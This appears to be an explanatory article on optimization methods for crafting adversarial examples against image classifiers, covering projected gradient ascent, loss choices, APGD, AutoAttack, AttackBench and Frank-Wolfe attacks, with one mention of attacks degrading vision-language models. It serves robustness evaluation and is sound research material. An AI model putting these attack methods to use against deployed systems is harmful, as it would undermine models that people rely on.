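# Alternatives to projected gradient ascent for finding adversarial examples

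## What problem does an attack on a classifier solve, and how does projected gradient ascent approach it?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the best-studied case, images, a classifier labels a photograph correctly but mislabels an altered copy that looks the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and co-authors described this effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since written many adversarial attacks, which are procedures for producing such inputs. They use these attacks largely to test models, since accuracy on ordinary images gives little idea of how a model behaves when someone is trying to make it fail.

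An attack on a classifier is an optimization method. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and co-authors made standard in a 2017 paper on training robust networks. Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent. It repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the model's loss, and brings it back within a set distance of the original whenever it goes too far. PGD is still commonly used. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran it on the image input of LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision, open models from 2023 and 2024 that answer questions about pictures, and both models' answers got worse. Other researchers have proposed replacing PGD with other optimization methods, such as Frank-Wolfe steps, conjugate gradients, evolutionary search or Bayesian optimization. These may find errors that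 PGD misses, depending on where PGD falls short.

### The inner maximization

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A loss L measures how badly the output fits the true label y. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss. An attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input to raise it:

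maximize L(x + δ, y) over all δ in S

Here δ is the perturbation and S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use. Researchers call this the inner maximization because it is nested inside a minimization in adversarial training, a defence in which developers train a network on attacked inputs. The developers adjust the network's weights to minimize the loss at the worst allowed perturbation.

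In most research S is, by convention, an Lp ball of radius ε, a mathematically convenient set containing all perturbations whose Lp norm is at most ε. Under the L-infinity norm, all pixels may change at once, each by at most ε. A common limit is 8/255, for instance on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The L2 norm is Euclidean length, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot by leaving the rest nearly alone. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and L0 counts the changed pixels. With any of these norms, x + δ must also be a valid image. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presents attacks for three of these distances and acknowledges that none of them matches human judgments of similarity perfectly.

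The threat model specifies the allowed set and what the attacker may know. A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. Researchers measure black-box attacks by the number of queries they use, where one query is one evaluation of the model on one input.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, so it lowers the loss measured against that label. Carlini and Wagner noted that an untargeted attack can also be built by running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the best result, which takes more computation but is often more accurate. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which hold ε fixed and optimize the loss, from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation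 that changes the label. PGD is a fixed-budget attack, though searching over ε turns it into a minimum-norm attack.

After attacking a whole test set, evaluators report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack breaks 40 of those. Robust accuracy is 50%. The attack success rate is also 50% under the definition that Cinà and colleagues use, which counts the ten images the model already had wrong as successes, but it is 44% if only the other 90 images are counted. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack can make a model seem more robust than it is.

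Finding the exact optimum is usually impractical because the loss of a neural network is not a concave function of δ and can have many separate peaks. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) still describes the exact optimum as very difficult to find. Brute force is also impractical, since a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and checking just the corners of the L-infinity ball around it would take 2³⁰⁷² evaluations.

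### Which loss to maximize

Madry and co-authors used the cross-entropy, the loss on which most classifiers train:

CE = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The main alternative is the margin loss, the lead of the strongest wrong class over the true one:

margin = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ, minus z_y

This objective is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Carlini and Wagner compared several such objectives in 2016 and found that the choice could greatly affect an attack's success.

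One reason is that the cross-entropy's gradient can vanish when the logits are large. Suppose the logits are (5, 2, 1) and the first class is correct, so the margin is −3 and the cross-entropy is about 0.07. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the wrong classes now have probabilities of around e⁻³⁰⁰ or less, which single precision rounds to zero. Each term of the cross-entropy's gradient has a factor of either pᵢ, for a wrong class i, or p_y − 1, for the correct class y. These factors are now all zero, so the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to step in. The margin's gradient, by contrast, becomes 100 times larger.

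Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this in a CIFAR-10 defence published in 2019. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predictions, gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. They proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits so that any rescaling cancels out.

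They then compared losses on 43 models built for L-infinity robustness. With the version of PGD that most often did best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy, 50.42% under the margin loss and 50.47% under DLR. Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses therefore lowered accuracy by more than four points with the same optimizer. On single models, the margin loss did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better, so the averages hide some bad failures. When a new optimizer is introduced with a new loss, the loss could account for the entire improvement.

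### The PGD step

Write gₜ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δₜ. For the L-infinity ball, PGD computes

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · sign(gₜ))

where α is the step size, sign replaces each entry of the gradient by +1, −1 or 0, and Π is the projection, which returns the nearest allowed point. The search begins at δ = 0 or at a random point of the ball. Evaluators often repeat it from several random starts and count the model as wrong on an input if any run succeeds. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a typical configuration: 20 steps of size ε/4 with three restarts.

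Under an L-infinity limit, the attack steps along the sign of the gradient g, rather than g itself, because this gives the largest predicted increase in loss. A small move v changes the loss by about Σᵢ gᵢvᵢ. The limit requires |vᵢ| ≤ α for each pixel separately, so each term is largest when vᵢ is α where the slope is positive and −α where it is negative. This step, α · sign(g), raises the linear estimate by α times the L1 norm of g. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) gives the same argument. With g = (3, −0.5) and α = 0.04, the sign step is (0.04, −0.04) and the predicted gain is 0.04 × 3.5 = 0.14. A step along the raw gradient, shrunk to fit the same limit, is (0.04, −0.0067) and gains only 0.123.

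Other norms lead to other steps. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (Leplat, Mayorga and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result for minimization, which carries over to ascent with the signs reversed. Under L2 the steepest direction is the gradient divided by its length, and under L1 it is a change to the single coordinate with the largest slope. In each case the step size acts as the radius within which the method relies on its linear estimate. The guarantee covers one short step on a linear approximation, not the outcome of a hundred such steps.

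Taking the sign also has a drawback, because it discards the size of each slope. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) compares it with the textbook projected gradient method, which moves each pixel in proportion to its slope. Taking the sign is equivalent to giving pixel i its own step size, α/|gᵢ|, so a pixel with almost no slope moves as far as the pixel with the steepest slope, even if the small slope is only noise.

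Two pixels are enough to follow the arithmetic. Let ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and start from δ = (0, 0).

| Step | Gradient signs | δ before projection | δ after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+, −) | (0.04, −0.04) | (0.04, −0.04) |
| 2 | (+, +) | (0.08, 0.00) | (0.08, 0.00) |
| 3 | (+, +) | (0.12, 0.04) | (0.10, 0.04) |

After the first step, the slope at the second pixel changes sign, so the attack reverses direction on that pixel. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that takes a single step of size ε, would have gone straight to (0.10, −0.10) and could not have corrected the second pixel.

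Projection has no effect until the third step, when the change to the first pixel exceeds the limit and the attack clips it to 0.10. Had that pixel started at a brightness of 0.95, the upper limit of 1 would have cut the change further, to 0.05. One clip enforces both limits exactly because each applies to a single coordinate. Projection onto an L2 ball of radius 0.1 instead shrinks the whole vector. The point (0.12, 0.04) has length 0.126, so it becomes (0.095, 0.032). Either calculation takes almost no compute compared with a gradient.

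### The "universal" adversary

Madry and co-authors argued in 2017 that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that it relies only on gradients. According to Durgule, their evidence was that runs from many random starting points reached similarly high losses. If that holds in general, a network that withstands PGD should withstand any other first-order attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives the claim some support. It reports attacks on nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations. The network that Madry and co-authors had trained against PGD kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims. The paper also states that the choice of optimizer matters far less than the decision to use an iterative one. If this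 is right, much of the later work on new optimizers makes only minor improvements.

Still, agreement among random starts is evidence of where PGD tends to end up, and it cannot rule out a higher maximum that few starting points lead to. All the restarts also share one step rule and one loss. In 2020, Croce and Hein compared step sizes on robust models, including Madry's. Over 1,000 iterations, PGD with momentum levelled off at suboptimal losses for every fixed step size they tried, while their Auto-PGD (APGD), which halves the step automatically, reached higher losses.

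A larger gap opens when the gradients themselves are no use. Gradient masking is the property of a model whose gradients are absent, tiny, noisy or misleading although adversarial examples exist nearby. The model with oversized logits was one case. Athalye and colleagues found masking in seven of their nine defences and sorted the causes into three groups:

- "shattered" gradients, from non-differentiable operations or numerical instability
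- "stochastic" gradients, from randomness at test time
- vanishing or exploding gradients, from very deep computations

The attacks broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partially. They still used ordinary gradient descent, but changed how the gradient was computed. For a non-differentiable layer, for instance, they used the real layer in the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it in the backward pass.

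A defence may be masking gradients if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, if a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based search misses. An attack with no limit on δ should succeed every time, so a success rate below 100% means the search is failing. Masking can also occur alongside ordinary local optima. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows a loss surface full of spikes. Freezing the defence's random preprocessing made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained.

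The last difficulty is the projection. Croce and Hein point out that simple formulas exist for projecting onto the L2 and L-infinity balls, and PGD's speed depends on them. A Wasserstein distance instead measures how much brightness an attacker moves between pixels and how far. With a limit on that distance, finding the nearest allowed image is itself an optimization problem, which PGD must solve at every step.

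### The parts of an attack

PGD combines six choices, and an alternative can change any of them.

| Part | Choice in standard L-infinity PGD | Examples of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sign of the current gradient | Add momentum, curvature or a learned rule |
| Step size | Fixed | Shrink it on a schedule or in response to progress |
| Handling of the constraint | Project after each step | Move towards a point already inside the set |
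| Source of slope information | Exact gradient of the model | Estimate slopes from queries or a substitute model |
| Starting point | The original input or a random point | Begin where another attack finished |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Margin or DLR loss |

Some of these choices recur among strong attacks. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks normalized the gradient or applied a linear projection to it, so the length of a step didn't depend on the size of the gradient. None of the first-placed attacks used a fixed step size. Momentum and related optimizers such as Adam appeared only occasionally. These are correlations, and the winning attacks also differed from PGD in other rows of the table.

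## How can a better optimizer be told apart from better tuning?

An attack with a new optimizer can beat PGD because it also uses a different loss, more restarts or a better step size, any of which can uncover errors by itself. To attribute the improvement to the optimizer, researchers have to hold everything else fixed.

### What a failed search leaves unknown

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, proposed a measure of what an attack misses. A model's true adversarial risk, L, is its average loss when every input carries the worst allowed perturbation. A real attack f yields a smaller number, L̂(f), the average loss at the perturbations that f actually finds. The model's obscurity to f is the difference:

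obscurity(f) = L − L̂(f)

If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, obscurity is the share of inputs for which an adversarial example exists but the attack fails to find one. If a model's worst-case accuracy is 40% and PGD leaves it at 55%, its obscurity to PGD is 15 points. In practice nobody knows the worst-case accuracy, but any second attack gives a lower bound on obscurity. If the second attack reduces accuracy to 48%, obscurity to PGD is at least 7 points. For one defence that Uesato and colleagues tested, the lower bound was above 65 points.

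An attack can only overestimate a model's robustness, because it can miss adversarial examples that exist, whereas test accuracy on a random sample of images is right on average. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use this asymmetry in *Adversarial Frontiers*. If a new defence looks worse after 4,000 queries per image than an established one did after 12,000, the evaluator can reject it without searching further, because more queries can't make it look better. If the new defence looks better, the evaluator has to keep going, because the shorter attack may have missed more adversarial examples.

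### Rules for a fair comparison

Both attacks should maximize the same loss, for the reasons given earlier, and have the same compute budget. That budget should be measured in forward and backward passes through the model, because the work done in an iteration varies between attacks. Cinà and colleagues point out that many attacks make one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while others add restarts or tune their own settings as they run. Both attacks should also use the same number of restarts, or at least count them toward the budget.

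A fair comparison also tunes the older attack as much as the new one. Croce and Hein compared their APGD with the best of six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Many comparisons run the older attack at a single default step size, so the new method may win only because that default was poor. Tuning on the same models that appear in the results creates a subtler bias. Scionis and colleagues avoided it by choosing their attack settings on 17 models and testing those settings on 13 others.

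Optimizers have to be compared on models that are hard to attack because they are robust, rather than because they mask their gradients. If nearly every attack succeeds on nearly every image, the success rates are too close to show which optimizer is better. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares four attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Their success rates ranged from 56.28% to 58.79% at ε = 8/255, but from 99.25% to 99.60% at 24/255, where the attack that had led at the smaller limit came second. Networks that mask their gradients mostly test how an optimizer copes with misleading gradients. APGD lost to ordinary PGD mainly on such networks, where a very large fixed step of 2ε worked best.

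Finally, a comparison needs to record which inputs each attack broke. The following numbers are invented, for 100 images that the model classifies correctly before any attack:

| | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Neither succeeds | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B | Accuracy under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pair 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 50% | 40% |

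Every attack here has a success rate of 50%. In the first pair B is redundant, while in the second it exposes ten errors that A missed. Liu and colleagues found something like the second case when they compared PGD with the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack, confined to the same L-infinity ball. PGD succeeded on 56.55% of the images and CW on 56.28%. Both broke 54.71%, while PGD alone broke another 1.84% and CW alone another 1.57%. APGD, by contrast, broke almost everything that PGD did and a further 0.73% of the images.

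The two middle columns also help to tell a real advantage from luck. A lead of ten images is convincing if one attack alone broke ten and the other alone broke none, but much less so if the counts were 60 and 50. Even a large number in the "only B" column doesn't prove that B searches differently, since a second run of A from new random starts would also break some images that the first run missed. The fair comparison for A plus B is therefore A with twice the budget.

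### APGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed APGD in 2020 so that users no longer have to choose a step size. The only setting left is the number of iterations. Under an L-infinity limit a run goes as follows:

1. Set the step size η to 2ε. This is the full width of the ball, so a sign step followed by projection normally lands on a corner of the allowed set.
2. At each iteration, take an ordinary PGD step to get a proposal z. Move three-quarters of the way towards z, add a quarter of the previous move, and project again: δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + 0.75(z − δₖ) + 0.25(δₖ − δₖ₋₁)).
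3. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve η. In a run of 100 iterations these come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
5. Halve η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if η stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since.
6. After halving, return to the best point found and continue from there.

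For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and a pixel with a positive slope went from a change of 0 to 0.04 in the last step. The proposed change exceeds ε, so the projection clips it to 0.10. The update then adds 75% of the distance to that clipped value and 25% of the last step, which makes the new change 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.095.

At the first checkpoint, η passes the first test only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. The second test catches an attack that repeats a cycle without making progress, such as three small rises followed by one large fall, which would always meet the 75% requirement. The checkpoints start far apart so that the attack can explore the whole ball with large steps before it settles on one region. With more iterations, APGD's loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

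AutoAttack combines APGD with two older methods and counts a model as wrong on an image if any of its four parts succeeds:

- APGD on the cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, with 100 iterations against each of the nine likeliest wrong classes
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest perturbation crossing the decision boundary, also against nine classes
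- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries

Croce and Hein ran this ensemble on 49 deterministic models from papers published up to 2020. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13. For the remaining model, the published figure was 0.03 points lower, but getting it had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. The measured robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from Madry and co-authors fell from 47.04% to 44.04%.

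These drops compare AutoAttack with whatever each paper's authors had originally run, so they don't isolate the new step rule. The comparison of losses on 43 models, described earlier, does so once APGD's results are set beside those of PGD. Both attacks had the same number of iterations, and the figures are average robust accuracies:

| | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
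| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |
| Difference due to APGD | 0.84 points | 0.96 points | 1.94 points |

Each column compares optimizers, and each row compares losses. APGD's adaptive steps lowered accuracy by about one to two points. As with PGD, replacing the cross-entropy loss had a larger effect, lowering accuracy under APGD by 4.5 to 5.5 points. However, the averages include some models with masked gradients, on which the cross-entropy fails badly. On models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss made a marginal difference.

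Some of the largest corrections to published accuracies are almost entirely due to the loss. One defence from 2020 had a published accuracy of 68.7%. APGD with the cross-entropy loss only reduced it to 71.40%, a weaker result than the original paper's attack, while APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 37.54%. Across all 49 models, APGD found a lower accuracy than the published one 21 times with the cross-entropy loss and 45 times with the targeted DLR loss.

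Targeting specific classes accounts for part of that second number. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version beat untargeted APGD with the same kind of loss on 35 of 36 models, by more than 12 points in one case. But the targeted version used nine runs per image and the untargeted version used five, so some of the advantage may come from the extra runs.

### AttackBench

Comparing attacks at a single ε can also mislead. Liu and colleagues' new attack succeeded on 1.51 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images than APGD at ε = 8/255, but 0.30 points fewer at 16/255. Cinà and colleagues built the AttackBench benchmark to score attacks over the whole range of ε.

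For every image, they record the smallest successful perturbation that each attack finds. They then form an ideal attack by taking, image by image, the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the benchmark. Let ε₀ be the limit at which this ideal attack has broken every image. An attack earns credit on an image according to how far its perturbation falls below ε₀, and its optimality is its total credit divided by that of the ideal attack. (The formal definition uses areas under curves of accuracy against ε, which comes to the same thing.)

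Suppose the smallest perturbations found by any attack on two images have sizes 2/255 and 4/255. Then ε₀ is 4/255, and the ideal attack's perturbation is 2/255 below ε₀ on the first image and equal to ε₀ on the second. An attack that finds 3/255 and 4/255 is only 1/255 below ε₀ on the first image, half as much as the ideal attack, so its optimality is 50%. A score of 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did better.

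The benchmark enforces the limit of 2,000 passes by wrapping each model in code that counts them. After an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can finish running but gets no more information about the model. The wrapper also saves the best perturbation found, because some implementations return the last one instead, as Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues showed in 2022. Attacks that use a fixed perturbation limit ε, such as PGD, run ten times with different values of ε, and fewer steps per run, to find the smallest value at which they succeed.

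Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, all from 2023 or earlier, these attacks came first:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, over 98% |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% |

All of these attacks use gradients. σ-zero replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation. PDPGD adjusts a penalty on the size of the perturbation as it runs, and DDN chooses the direction of a step separately from the length of the whole perturbation. Under L-infinity, the basic iterative method, which is close to plain PGD, scored 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet, where untargeted APGD scored 97%.

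Differences between copies of the same attack were much larger. For L1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the widely used ART library. The ART version made five random starts by default where the original made one, so it ran out of passes before it could try smaller limits. For L-infinity on ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% with its default cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 97% with its default DLR loss. A researcher who picked the weaker copy as a baseline could beat "APGD" by more than 50 points without improving on the algorithm.

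The ranking is limited as evidence about optimizers. Cinà and colleagues ran nearly every attack with its default settings and its own loss, so they ranked each optimizer together with those choices. Two of the nine models were also undefended. No attack reached 100%, so combining attacks should do better than using any single one.

Scionis and colleagues tested this in July 2026. They built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks by adding queries wherever these most improved average optimality, then compared them with AutoAttack on 13 robust models not used in the design. With 12,000 queries per image and AutoAttack's usual limits, the new ensemble lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did for L2 and 0.6 points more for L1. For L-infinity, AutoAttack did better by 0.2 points, even though it averaged no more than about 6,700 queries per image on any of these models.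 They suggest this is probably because researchers have worked on L-infinity attacks so much that little is left to gain. All the attacks in their pool rely on gradients, though, so the result can't rule out errors that only a gradient-free search would find.

### Changing only the loss

Two attacks from 2026 keep PGD-style steps but change the objective. Their results suggest how large an improvement a new optimizer must make to matter.

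Liu and colleagues start from a flaw in the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the true class. An attack can therefore raise the loss by spreading probability over many wrong classes without any of them overtaking the true class. In one of their examples, PGD lowered the true class to 30.25%, for a loss of 1.196, but failed because the most likely wrong class had only 20.24%. Another attack succeeded with a lower loss of 1.057, leaving the true class at 34.74% but raising one wrong class to 57.45%.

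Their attack, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), therefore works in stages. The first stage lowers the probability of the true class. The later stages use a ratio similar to the DLR loss, but computed from probabilities, to raise the strongest wrong class while holding down the second, third, fourth and fifth most probable classes in turn. Each stage starts where the previous one finished. With 500 iterations, SDM runs four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage.

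In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (presented April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity make a smaller change, starting APGD with the cross-entropy loss and then switching to the DLR loss. Their best version, A+, also takes a few early steps away from the class currently ranked tenth, until the class in tenth place stops changing. Starting with DLR and then switching to cross-entropy consistently gave weaker attacks.

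The gains depend heavily on the baseline. The first three rows below give the range of averages over two architectures and three datasets, all under L-infinity limits:

| New attack | Baseline | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SDM | PGD | 4.5 to 5.5 |
| SDM | APGD | 3.9 to 4.6 |
| SDM | Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.4 to 2.6 |
| AutoAttack with SDM in place of APGD | AutoAttack | 0.4 on average |
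| Version A+ | Untargeted APGD with DLR | 0.2 to 1.5 |
| Version A+ plus targeted APGD | Untargeted plus targeted APGD | 0.03 at most |

SDM's advantage shrinks by more than half when the baseline is Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a margin loss. On a ResNet-34 trained with a 2020 defence called MART, for instance, SDM succeeded on 54.43% of CIFAR-10 images, Carlini and Wagner's attack on 53.70%, and PGD on 48.47%. PGD ran with a single step size of 2/255. Most of the headline gain of about five points therefore seems to come from replacing the cross-entropy loss, and the rest from the stages.

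Version A+ is a cleaner comparison because it keeps APGD's step rule and takes about as long as APGD. On 12 robust models released by 2024, its accuracy figures were within 0.2 points of targeted APGD's on all but one, and on the eight models tested with a single restart, it took between an eighth and a fifth of targeted APGD's time. But targeted APGD would have found nearly all of the extra errors anyway, which is why the last row of the table is almost zero. SDM came within 0.25 points of AutoAttack on average with 15% to 20% of the computation. Both methods are useful mainly because they save computation.

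If a new optimizer gained one or two points on robust models, using the same loss and the same number of gradients, it would match APGD's gain over well-tuned PGD.

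## Does replacing projection with a Frank-Wolfe step find more errors?

PGD takes a step and then projects the result back onto the set of allowed perturbations δ. A Frank-Wolfe attack instead moves δ towards a point already in that set, so it needs no projection. In published experiments, it has sometimes succeeded in fewer steps than PGD or with smaller perturbations, but there is much less evidence that it finds errors that a well-tuned PGD misses.

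### The Frank-Wolfe step

Each iteration has two parts. The attack finds the point s of the allowed set S at which the linear estimate of the loss is highest, then moves part of the way there:

sₜ = the point s in S that maximizes Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ

δₜ₊₁ = (1 − γ)δₜ + γsₜ

Here g is the gradient at the current point, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1 that acts as the step size. The routine that finds s is a linear minimization oracle (LMO). It returns the point where a linear function is smallest, so an attack that wants a high loss gives it the gradient with its signs reversed. The second part cannot leave S as long as S is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The L1, L2 and L-infinity balls are all convex, and each has a simple formula for s:

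| Limit | The point s | Where it puts the budget |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | ε · sign(g) | Every pixel at its limit |
| L2 | ε · g / (length of g) | All pixels, in proportion to their slopes |
| L1 | ±ε at the pixel with the steepest slope, 0 elsewhere | One pixel |

These are the steepest steps described earlier, enlarged to the full radius of the ball. Under an L-infinity limit, the update becomes

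δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γε · sign(gₜ) − γδₜ

The first two terms are an ordinary PGD step of size γε. The third shrinks the perturbation, moving the image back towards the original.

In the earlier two-pixel example, with ε = 0.1, PGD's first step led to δ = (0.04, −0.04), where both slopes were positive, so Frank-Wolfe's target from there is the corner (0.10, 0.10). With γ = 0.5, the sign step leads to (0.09, 0.01) and the pull then moves it to (0.07, 0.03), halfway to the corner. PGD went to (0.08, 0.00) instead. If the signs stay the same, Frank-Wolfe next moves to (0.085, 0.065) and keeps halving its distance to the corner without ever reaching it, while PGD's first pixel reaches the limit on the next step.

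*Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) shows that the final perturbation is a weighted average of all the points that the LMO returned. A common schedule sets the step size γ to 2/(k + 2) at step k, counting from zero. The first three steps then use γ = 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and their LMO points make up 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 of the perturbation after the third step. Under an L-infinity limit, each pixel ends at +ε or −ε only if its slope had the same sign at every step. With this schedule the first step goes all the way to a corner, as the fast gradient sign method does, so Frank-Wolfe stays well inside the ball only if γ starts small.

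Avoiding projection saves almost no time under L2 and L-infinity limits, but it can save a lot under others. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (Braun, Carderera and colleagues, 2022) compares the costs for several sets, including a limit on the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Projecting onto this set takes a full singular value decomposition, while the LMO needs only the leading singular vectors. *Generating Structured Adversarial Attacks Using Frank-Wolfe Method* (2021) applies limits of this kind to each colour channel to produce perturbations with a visible structure. Avoiding projection may also save time under Wasserstein limits.

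### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The LMO also gives a measure of how much the attack could still gain. The Frank-Wolfe gap is the rise in loss that the linear estimate predicts for moving all the way to s:

gap(δ) = Σᵢ gᵢ(sᵢ − δᵢ)

If the gradient at (0.04, −0.04) were (3, 0.5), the gap would be 3 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.25. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a stationary point, where no allowed move increases the linear estimate. The length of the gradient is a poor test of stationarity, because at a maximum on the edge of the ball the gradient can still be large and point outwards.

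Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, proved that the smallest gap along the path shrinks at a rate of O(1/√T), where T is the number of steps. Halving the bound takes four times as many steps. Without momentum, the argument is short:

1. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance moved. Let D be the diameter of the allowed set.
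2. Each step then raises the loss by at least γ · gap − Mγ²D²/2. The second term allows for the error in the linear estimate.
3. The loss can rise by at most H in total, where H is the difference between its maximum and its starting value.
4. The average gap over T steps is therefore at most H/(γT) + MγD²/2. Choosing γ in proportion to 1/√T makes both terms shrink like 1/√T.

Chen and colleagues' attack also uses momentum. It gives the LMO a running average of gradients, mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ, instead of the latest gradient. The bound grows with β and is about 2.6 times larger at β = 0.9 than at β = 0, so this theorem doesn't explain any benefit momentum may have in practice.

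The guarantee is also weak for finding errors. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its smoothness assumption does not hold for neural networks in general, though they cite evidence that batch normalization, a common network component, makes the loss smoother. Even where the assumption holds, a stationary point may be a minor local maximum with a much higher one elsewhere in the ball. In the extreme case of the classifier with oversized logits, the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero, so the gap is zero at the original image and the bound is met before the attack has moved. The theory also does not predict that Frank-Wolfe will be faster than PGD per step, since Braun and colleagues note that it needs about as many LMO calls as projection methods need projections.

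### Fewer steps and smaller changes on undefended models

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on two undefended networks. One classified MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and the other was Inception V3, which classifies ImageNet photographs. They used 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images, gave each a target label, and tuned the step size of every iterative attack. MI-FGSM in the table is essentially PGD with momentum.

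| Attack | MNIST success (ε = 0.3) | Average steps | Distortion | ImageNet success (ε = 0.05) | Average steps | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
| Frank-Wolfe | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

All three iterative attacks succeeded on every image, so this experiment cannot show whether one of them finds more errors. Frank-Wolfe took fewer steps than PGD on ImageNet (4.8 versus 8.7), but most of that reduction probably comes from momentum, because MI-FGSM, which also uses momentum, took only 5.0.

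The difference in distortion on ImageNet looks more impressive, but the step sizes account for much of it. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the pull towards the original image. They chose γ = 0.1 for Frank-Wolfe, so its first step changes each pixel by at most a tenth of the 0.05 limit, or 0.005. After k steps, no pixel can have changed by more than 0.05 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ), which is about 0.020 for five steps. An attack that succeeds after 4.8 steps on average can therefore hardly have a distortion much above the reported 0.019. PGD used steps of 0.03 and could reach the limit in two. The smallest PGD step they tried on ImageNet was 0.01, twice the size of Frank-Wolfe's first step, so they never tested whether PGD with equally small steps would also succeed with small changes.

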